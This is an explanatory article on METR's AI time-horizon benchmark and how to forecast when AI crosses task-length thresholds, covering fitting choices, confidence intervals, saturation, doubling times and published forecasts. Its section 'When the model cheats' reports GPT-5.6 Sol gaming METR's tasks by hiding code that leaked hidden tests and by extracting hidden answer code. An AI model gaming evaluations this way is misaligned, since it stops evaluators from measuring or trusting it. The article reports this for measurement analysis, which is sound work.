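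Some of this contrast probably comes from the way METR fits its curve. Barry found that the fit is very sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. These failures make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% time horizon. He tested this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Barry also describes a fitting error that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% time horizons. METR corrected it in March 2026.

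Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues, by contrast, that the 80% figures overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Credible analyses disagree about whether the figures are too high or too low, so the level of the 80% time horizon is very uncertain. If the error varies from model to model, the gap is uncertain too.

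Another approach is to compare AI with people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer, instead of using a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's time horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than METR's human testers. This time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. At those rates, the time between two thresholds would be under 4 months instead of nearly 14 if the second task length were four times the first.

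But the result depends on how well the people did. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* acknowledges that if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. A measure this sensitive to human performance is a poor basis for a forecasting question.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% success standard. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had become too capable for the tests to measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary and low success rate, and that the tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers unreliability the central weakness of generative AI, and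 a chart that requires only 50% success doesn't address it.

METR accepts much of this. Kwa writes that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the AI, and that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

METR favors 50% mainly because it can be measured more reliably, since the midpoint of the curve depends less on the curve's exact shape than the ends do. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods Barry tried, and the 80% time horizon varied by a factor of 2. METR also reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects trends at higher success rates to be similar too. Even Nathan Witkin, who rejects METR's benchmark as a guide to AI's wider effects, agrees in *Against the METR graph* that models improve at a similar rate on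 the 80% version.

Marcus's objection therefore applies more strongly to claims about what AI can be trusted to do than to estimates of how fast it is improving. But nobody has measured the trend at 95% or 99%, so METR's expectation that it matches the 50% trend is still a guess.

An AI with a 50% success rate at a given task length also has better odds on some of those tasks than on others, as GPT-5's results showed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how far the 50% time horizon falls if a model must succeed on four runs in a row. If the runs were independent and all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the horizon would fall by a factor of about five, assuming a slope of b = 0.7. On the January 2026 suite, it fell by a factor of only about 2.4. Models are fairly consistent about which tasks they can do, so a user who knows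 which tasks those are can get much better than even odds.

For a question about the speed of progress, 50% is the better choice because the crossing dates are less sensitive to the fit. A forecaster who cares about dependable use might still choose 80% and accept less precise dates. Choosing 80% also postpones running out of tasks, as Marcus's point about room for improvement implies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours but an 80% time horizon of only a little over one hour.

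## When has a model crossed a threshold?

After fixing the thresholds and the success rate, a forecaster still has to decide which model reached each threshold first and what date to assign to that crossing. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses release dates only to plot the time horizons, not to estimate them. A forecaster can therefore keep METR's time horizons and use different dates.

### Which day counts?

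A company finishes training a model, often uses it internally for a while, and then releases it. At some point an evaluator publishes a time horizon for it. The date of any of these events could count as the crossing date.

Pfau used release dates. On the first suite, this gives a gap of 222 days between o3 (past 1 hour) and Claude Opus 4.5 (past 4 hours). Using publication dates makes the gap 247 days because, according to the update log on METR's web page, METR added o3 on the day of its release but didn't add Opus 4.5 until 19 December 2025, 25 days after its release.

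The lag varies because measuring a model takes work. METR has to get access to the model, choose a scaffold and launch about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take a day, but the software or the tasks often break, and several people check any run that looks like reward hacking. METR says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in the log after 39 days. METR can also publish early if it gets access in advance. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch.

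Training end dates are harder to find than release dates and can be much earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions an Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased on 5 November. METR's chart covers only public models, so for a question that relies on the chart, such a model would not count until its release, however capable it was.

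These delays leave the gap unchanged only if they are equal at both thresholds. If a company holds back the model that crosses the lower threshold for one month and the model that crosses the upper one for four, the gap between releases is three months longer than the gap between the ends of training. Someone worried about what companies do with their own models would want the end-of-training dates. For most forecasting questions, the release date is the practical choice because anyone can check it.

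METR also doesn't measure every model. On its page, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons, and asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If one of the missing models was the first to cross a threshold, the recorded date is too late.

The last choice is whose test set-up to accept, which can affect when the 2-hour threshold was crossed. In the table METR published with its enlarged suite in January 2026, o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes. METR had also just switched to new testing software, and to compare the two systems it ran o3 on the enlarged suite with each, getting 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. By the table, o3 crossed 2 hours on 16 April 2025. By either of the other figures, o3 fell just short, and GPT-5 (214 minutes), released on 7 August, was the first to cross.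 A difference of two to five minutes, far too small to be meaningful, moves the date by 113 days.

### Did o3 really pass 2 hours?

METR's 95% confidence interval for o3's time horizon is 74 to 201 minutes. METR calculates such intervals with a method called a hierarchical bootstrap, which Barry's note for METR describes. A program draws families of tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from those families and attempts from those tasks. It fits the success curve to this resampled data and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

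The interval shows how far o3's time horizon might have differed if METR had happened to collect other tasks of the same kind. The "true" time horizon, in this sense, is what METR would find with an unlimited supply of such tasks. The interval matters when asking what o3 can do, but not when asking whether METR's published number is above 120, since that number is 121.

The chance that o3's true time horizon exceeds 2 hours can be estimated by assuming that the error is *log-normal*. This means that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true value, so METR is as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.5 as too low by the same factor. The calculation also assumes that nothing else is known about o3. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation is

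s = (ln 201 − ln 74) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.255

The estimate is above the threshold by

(ln 121 − ln 120) / 0.255 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

which corresponds to a probability of about 51%. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using METR's January figures.

| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Chance that the true value is above 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 1% |
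| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | over 99% |

Opus 4 also came out before GPT-5, so it could add to the chance of an early crossing. The chance that at least one of the three models before GPT-5 had truly passed 2 hours would be about 65% if the models' errors were independent, and would stay at 51% if the errors were entirely shared. Either way, AI had very likely reached a 2-hour time horizon by August 2025, but it is unclear whether it had done so in April.

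METR's intervals leave out the noise in the human times, an error that matters most for high thresholds. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. The largest values in a noisy list tend to be too high, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, though he can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes to 224, below the 4-hour threshold.

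### Why crossing dates tend to be early

Suppose that five models all have a true time horizon of 90 minutes and that METR measures each with an error as large as o3's. Any one of them has about a 13% chance of being measured at 2 hours or more. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is measured that high is

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

Half the time, then, the record would show a model crossing 2 hours when no model's true time horizon was above 90 minutes. The "first model to pass" rule selects the model with the luckiest measurement, and each additional model tested increases the chance of a false crossing.

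In practice, models share part of their error. If the independent part were half as large, the chance of a false crossing in this example would fall to about 6%. The shared part moves the crossing dates for both thresholds, so it has little effect on the gap between them.

The bias is also smaller when models improve quickly, and it is largest when many models of similar ability are just below a threshold. Suppose a new leading model comes out every 43 days and is a third of a doubling better than the last, which matches a doubling time of 129 days, and the trend passes the threshold halfway between two releases. With independent errors as large as o3's, the model recorded as crossing first is still below the threshold in 39% of cases, the right model in 41% and a later one in 20%. On average, the recorded date is about 12 days early.

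A constant bias would shift both threshold dates equally and leave the gap unchanged, but the errors get larger as models approach the limit of the task suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the log-normal assumption, this implies an error two and a half times as large as o3's. The upper threshold's date is then likely to be too early by more than the lower one's, which shortens the gap and can make steady progress look like a jump.

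### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. When models can solve nearly everything in a test, called *saturation*, their scores ordinarily bunch up near the maximum. In METR's test, Lee explains, the confidence interval becomes much wider instead, because no tasks are left that could put an upper bound on the model's ability.

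Suppose a model completes 60% of 16-hour tasks, on a suite with no tasks much longer than that. Its 50% time horizon lies beyond the data, so METR's formula has to extrapolate. The estimate is 24 hours if the slope b is 0.7, and 36 hours if b is 0.35. Barry's test with the short tasks showed that a few failures on easy tasks can change the slope that much.

A single long task can also change an estimate substantially. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. He was apparently using the figure from before METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered it to 12. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either, and says it is very hard to tell levels of ability apart in this range.

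METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, so success or failure on one of them changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, the day it put this model on its chart.

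This result is good evidence that AI had passed the working-day threshold of 8 hours, since even the lower end of the interval is above it. The interval also includes 40 hours, so Mythos Preview may have crossed the working-week threshold or may have been far below it. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether that crossing came in March 2026 or later. The 16 hours is a floor, so using it as an estimate in the gap formula would understate progress by an unknown amount.

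Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if METR could find an experienced programmer willing to spend several weeks on it.

### When the model cheats

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the January 2026 suite, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

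METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated one estimate that discards those attempts and another that counts them as successes. The table compares the three estimates with thresholds of a working day, week and month.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | 8 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | crossed | not crossed | not crossed |
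| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | crossed | crossed | crossed |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to more than a year and a half of progress.

None of the rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have succeeded without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got a different spread.

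METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots, which is a reason to doubt the scale.

METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is consistent with the 11.3-hour figure, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's and below Mythos Preview's. That judgment is reasonable for assessing risk, but a forecaster can't use it to test whether progress has sped up, because it partly assumes that the trend has continued.

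### Stricter rules and their cost

Question writers can make crossing dates more reliable by requiring more evidence before they count a crossing. The recorded dates then come later, as with the 2-hour threshold in the January 2026 table.

| Rule | Model that satisfies it | Crossing date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 2 hours | o3 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| The chance of a true value above 2 hours is at least 90% | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 days |
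| A second model is also measured at 2 hours or more | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 days |
| The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 2 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 222 days |

The lower-end rule protects best against lucky measurements, but like the simple rule, its result can depend on tiny differences. GPT-5 failed it by three minutes. It also delays the crossing of high thresholds more than low ones. On a steady trend, the delay is roughly the doubling time multiplied by log₂(estimate ÷ lower end). With a doubling time of 129 days, that is about 92 days for an interval shaped like o3's and about 152 for one shaped like Claude Opus 4.6's. The rule would therefore add about two months to a gap between thresholds in those two ranges, so a gap that is still short under this rule is fairly strong evidence of fast progress.

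Waiting for a second model to confirm the crossing is simpler. The author can still date the crossing to the first model, so forecasters wait longer for the answer but the gap between thresholds doesn't grow. However, both models are tested on much the same tasks, so the second result can repeat the error in the first.

Another option is to fit a trend line through all the leading models and use the date the line reaches the threshold, so that the result doesn't depend on a single measurement. But the line isn't stable until several later models are included, and it smooths over the kind of sudden jump that the question is meant to detect.

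Saturation needs a separate rule, under which no estimate above the suite's reliable limit counts until the evaluator has harder tasks. The wait can be long: 196 days passed between METR's warning in May and the update by Kinniment and colleagues in November. A rule on cheating adds no delay if the author adopts METR's standard scoring in advance, but it will date a crossing too late whenever a model cheats on tasks it could have done without cheating.

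## How long a gap does the existing trend predict?

Going from 30 minutes to 2 hours takes two doublings, so the expected gap is twice the doubling time. The table below lists several published doubling times. TH1.0 is METR's first task suite, and TH1.1 is the larger one from January 2026. The 207-day figure comes from the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, and the other figures come from METR's January release.

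| Suite | Release dates of the models in the fit | Doubling time | Gap for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 (2025 paper) | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 414 days (13.6 months) |
| TH1.0 | from 2019 | 195.8 days | 392 days (12.9 months) |
| TH1.0 | from 2023 | 165.3 days | 331 days (10.9 months) |
| TH1.0 | from 2024 | 108.9 days | 218 days (7.2 months) |
| TH1.1 | from 2019 | 196.5 days | 393 days (12.9 months) |
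| TH1.1 | from 2023 | 130.8 days | 262 days (8.6 months) |
| TH1.1 | from 2024 | 88.6 days | 177 days (5.8 months) |

The longest predicted gap is more than twice the shortest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting year, and some from the change of suite. A second-hand doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 suite would give a gap of about 219 days, which is in the lower half of the table.

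### Why the starting year matters so much

The doubling time comes from a single trend line, so it is a kind of average over the whole period. If progress sped up during that period, starting the fit later gives a shorter doubling time.

Three models on TH1.1 show the change of pace. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached about 5 minutes, so half a doubling took 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes. That is six more doublings in 18 months, or about one every three months. A fit that starts in 2024 covers almost only this fast stretch and leaves out the several years of slower growth that a fit from 2019 includes.

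There is little of the recent data that a forecaster would prefer to use to predict the next gap. METR measured only 14 models on TH1.1 and gave no confidence interval for the fit from 2024. For the fit from 2023, the 95% interval is 107 to 161 days per doubling, so the expected gap is 214 to 322 days. Lee also warns that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain.

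Even if the speed-up is real, it may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning* makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company can increase its spending on this very quickly while it's a small part of the budget, but not once it's a large part. On this view, the fast trend since 2024 is partly a one-off boost, so a forecaster should use a doubling time between the recent and long-run figures.

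METR hadn't yet published its trend in August 2024, but a forecaster answering Pfau's question then who had worked out the long-run doubling time of 207 days would have predicted a gap of 414 days, or about 14 months, between 30 minutes and 2 hours. That is seven weeks over Pfau's limit of one year, so the forecaster would have leaned towards NO.

Fitting the trend only to recent models wouldn't have fixed the problem at that time. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024, and the next eight leading models all had longer time horizons than it predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings. The prediction was too low because the earlier data included too little of the period of faster growth.

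### Turning the estimate into a range

The formula gives a single number, but several things can make the actual gap longer or shorter even if the trend continues.

The best time horizon rises only when a new model comes out, so the actual gap can differ from the predicted one. Suppose that a new leading model appears every 60 days and the doubling time is 131 days. The formula predicts a gap of 262 days, but the actual gap has to be a multiple of 60. It will be 240 days about 64% of the time and 300 days about 36% of the time, depending on when the releases fall.

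Models also land above or below the trend line. Suppose a typical model misses it by a third of a doubling, or about 44 days of progress. The misses at the two thresholds can add up or cancel out. If they are independent, together they typically change the gap by 44 × √2, or about 62 days.

The doubling time is uncertain too. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 days per doubling, so 28 days for two doublings. The timing of releases adds a standard deviation of about 24 days. Independent errors combine as squares:

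√(28² + 62² + 24²) ≈ 72 days

About 95% of gaps should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, or between roughly 120 and 400 days. The chance of a gap longer than a year is about 8%. These figures rely on invented values for the release schedule and the scatter, but they show how wide a realistic range is.

For the 2024 forecaster, the same calculation uses a doubling time of 207 days and similar scatter. It gives a standard deviation of about 105 days and about a one-in-three chance of a gap under a year. Someone who fully trusted the long-run trend should therefore not have been very surprised by Pfau's YES.

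A more flexible way to get a range is *resampling*, as in METR's bootstrap. Malo and colleagues resampled the leading models instead of the tasks and fitted a new trend line to each random selection. They extended each line until it reached a working week (40 hours) and a working month (167 hours). Repeating this 10,000 times gave them 10,000 possible dates for each threshold.

Extrapolating the trend in models since 2023 puts the 40-hour crossing around December 2026 and the 167-hour crossing around September 2027. The 5th-to-95th percentile range for the second date is April 2027 to February 2028. The slower trend since 2019 gives November 2027 and November 2028. The gap is therefore about nine months on the trend since 2023 and twelve months on the trend since 2019.

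The gap is easier to predict than either date. A steeper line reaches both thresholds earlier, so much of the uncertainty cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. The two dates have to come from the same random selection, because combining the earliest date for one threshold with the latest for the other would mix two different trends.

When the trend line is straight, the gap in each random selection is the line's doubling time multiplied by 2.06, because going from 40 to 167 hours takes 2.06 doublings. Malo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days for the doubling time, so the gap ranges from 210 to 318 days. That range is about three and a half months wide, compared with ten months for the date when the trend reaches 167 hours.

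This range is still too narrow for a forecast. Malo and colleagues acknowledge that their resampling accounts for the choice of models but not tasks. It also leaves out the scatter of individual models and the timing of releases. A forecaster could include scatter and timing by simulating a series of future releases around each line and recording the first simulated model past each threshold.

### Could each doubling take less time than the last?

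So far, every doubling has been assumed to take the same time. If each one takes less time than the last, growth is *superexponential*, and the line on METR's logarithmic chart curves upwards. The gap between two thresholds then depends on how high they are as well as on their ratio.

The usual argument for this is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one hour to two. Cotra explains this by how people divide work. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the result of the last. They can split a month-long project more easily, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do the pieces, and keep good enough records to coordinate them, might not need much more ability to do the whole project.

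Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person working alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team needs 30 hours for a task that takes one person 40 hours, and 50 hours for a task that takes one person 167 hours. Team time increases by only 0.74 doublings between the two tasks, while solo time increases by 2.06. If AI's ability measured in team time doubled every 131 days, the gap would be 96 days instead of 270.

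Cotra doubts that this works fully. Human teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project, and she suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

Suppose that task length takes 131 days to double from 5 to 10 hours and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

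| Increase in time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 hours | 131 days | 131 days |
| 10 to 20 hours | 131 days | 118 days |
| 20 to 40 hours | 131 days | 106 days |
| 40 to 80 hours | 131 days | 95 days |
| 80 to 160 hours | 131 days | 86 days |
| 160 to 167 hours | 8 days | 5 days |
| **Gap from 40 to 167 hours** | **270 days** | **186 days** |

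If each doubling is faster than the last, the gap from a working week to a working month is nearly three months shorter than with a constant doubling time. Much of that reduction depends on when the doublings start to speed up. If the doubling from 40 to 80 hours took 131 days and only later doublings were faster, the gap would be 255 days, only about two weeks shorter than with a constant doubling time.

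A constant doubling time of 88.6 days, METR's figure for models since 2024, gives a gap of 183 days, almost the same as the 186 in the table. A forecaster who observed a gap of about six months could not tell from that alone whether doubling times were getting shorter. The predictions differ more for the next gap, from a working month to a working year (2,000 hours). A constant doubling time gives about 317 days, and a shrinking one gives about 241.

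If the shrinking version is extended indefinitely, the time horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so all future doublings together take 131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1,310 days, counting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Someone who accepts the extreme form of Cotra's argument could read this as the date when AI can handle projects of any length. But the forecast depends on a seemingly modest 10% reduction per doubling, and small changes to that percentage move the date by years.

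### How the AI Futures Project uses the trend

The best-known forecasts with superexponential growth come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, the original scenario was that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year.

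The group's later AI Futures Model separates two reasons why growth in the time horizon might speed up. It relates the time horizon to *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. A given increase in effective compute might produce more doublings once tasks are already long, as in Cotra's argument. AI might also speed up AI research, which would make effective compute grow faster. Either would shorten the gap, and both could happen at once.

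The model was built to predict the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised several of the model's inputs in April. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because of METR's new suite and partly because the latest models kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

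His date depends on growth speeding up. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. Reaching a working year from there takes about 11 doublings. At a constant four months each, that would take until late 2029, more than a year after his median.

By August the group was less comfortable with this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and their different assumptions lead to very different dates.

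They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus one to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5, and the next doubling makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI. This method avoids converting task lengths into usefulness, but it depends on how accurately companies can measure the speed-up.

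The group's latest forecasts, from 10 November 2026, are for much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

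The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

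If the historical pace is one doubling every 131 days, task length would take 270 days to grow from 40 to 167 hours. A 1.7-fold speed-up would shorten that gap to about 159 days. But the speed-up applies to one company, and the 131-day doubling time may already include some of it.

The methods behind the November forecast give different dates. Extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. The AI Futures Model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. It predicts slower progress if the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the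 main conclusions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its full extent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

### How have the forecasts done?

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast that depends directly on the doubling time. Her median for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. When she published it, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours. She reasoned that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median because progress might have sped up.

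Her answer would have depended heavily on the fitting period. The table extends Opus 4.5's TH1.1 time horizon of 320 minutes over the 402 days from its release to 31 December 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the first row, and even her 80th percentile was below the second. She didn't have these figures, since METR released them two weeks after her forecast.

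After METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". She noted that, at least some of the time, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Her new year-end guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

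The evidence since then suggests that the January median was too low, but it doesn't confirm the revision. The highest estimate that Malo and colleagues report from TH1.1 is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. That was already above Cotra's original 20th percentile with more than eight months to go, but it is also above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring performance on long tasks.

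*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted too much growth in its first year. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that its superexponential curve put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had just been measured at 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's level that year, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was at 27 minutes.

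A forecaster who rejected the superexponential curve in December 2025 because it was off by a factor of nine would have seen most of that difference disappear by April 2026. For the April model with the 17.4-hour estimate, Malo and colleagues report an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, more than seven times GPT-5's figure. Part of that increase may come from the new suite and from METR's correction to its curve-fitting in March, and the model was near the limit of what the suite can measure.

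## What happens to the gap when the measuring method changes?

METR changed how it measures time horizons three times in 2026. It enlarged its task suite in January, corrected an error in its curve fitting in March and published a new suite in November. The January and March changes altered the time horizons of models already released, so they can also alter the gap between two thresholds that AI passed long ago.

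### The larger suite of January 2026

METR added 73 tasks to the 170 in TH1.0 and removed 15, which brought TH1.1 to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human completion time and 13 both. Only 102 tasks are the same in both versions, fewer than half of the new suite. METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors or models could easily exploit it.

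TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the 14, so the added precision depends more on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

The table lists the models for which METR's January comparison gives both values. The last column converts each change into days of progress, using the TH1.1 figure of 131 days per doubling for models since 2023.

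| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change | Equivalent in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% | −82 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% | −162 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% | +13 days |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% | +48 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% | +30 days |
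| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% | +83 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% | +19 days |

From TH1.0 to TH1.1, time horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. If every time horizon had changed by the same percentage, the gaps would have stayed about the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this is a natural result of updating the suite without a rigid rule for choosing tasks. TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different quantity from TH1.0, and does so more precisely.

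METR also notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This offers limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites overlap a lot, so their results should agree more closely than the intervals require. The new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, below the old interval's lower end of 4.0 minutes.

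METR also checked the effect of its new testing software by running five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. With the new software, o3's result fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of the five, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, which METR takes as a sign that they are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

On the new tasks, o3's result was within a few minutes of 2 hours with either program, so its rise above 2 hours is due to the tasks, not the software. METR likewise attributes most of the changes in the other models' results to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, not to the software.

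### The gap from 30 minutes to 2 hours on TH1.1

On TH1.0, GPT-5 was the first model to reach 2 hours. On TH1.1 it was o3, which came out 113 days earlier.

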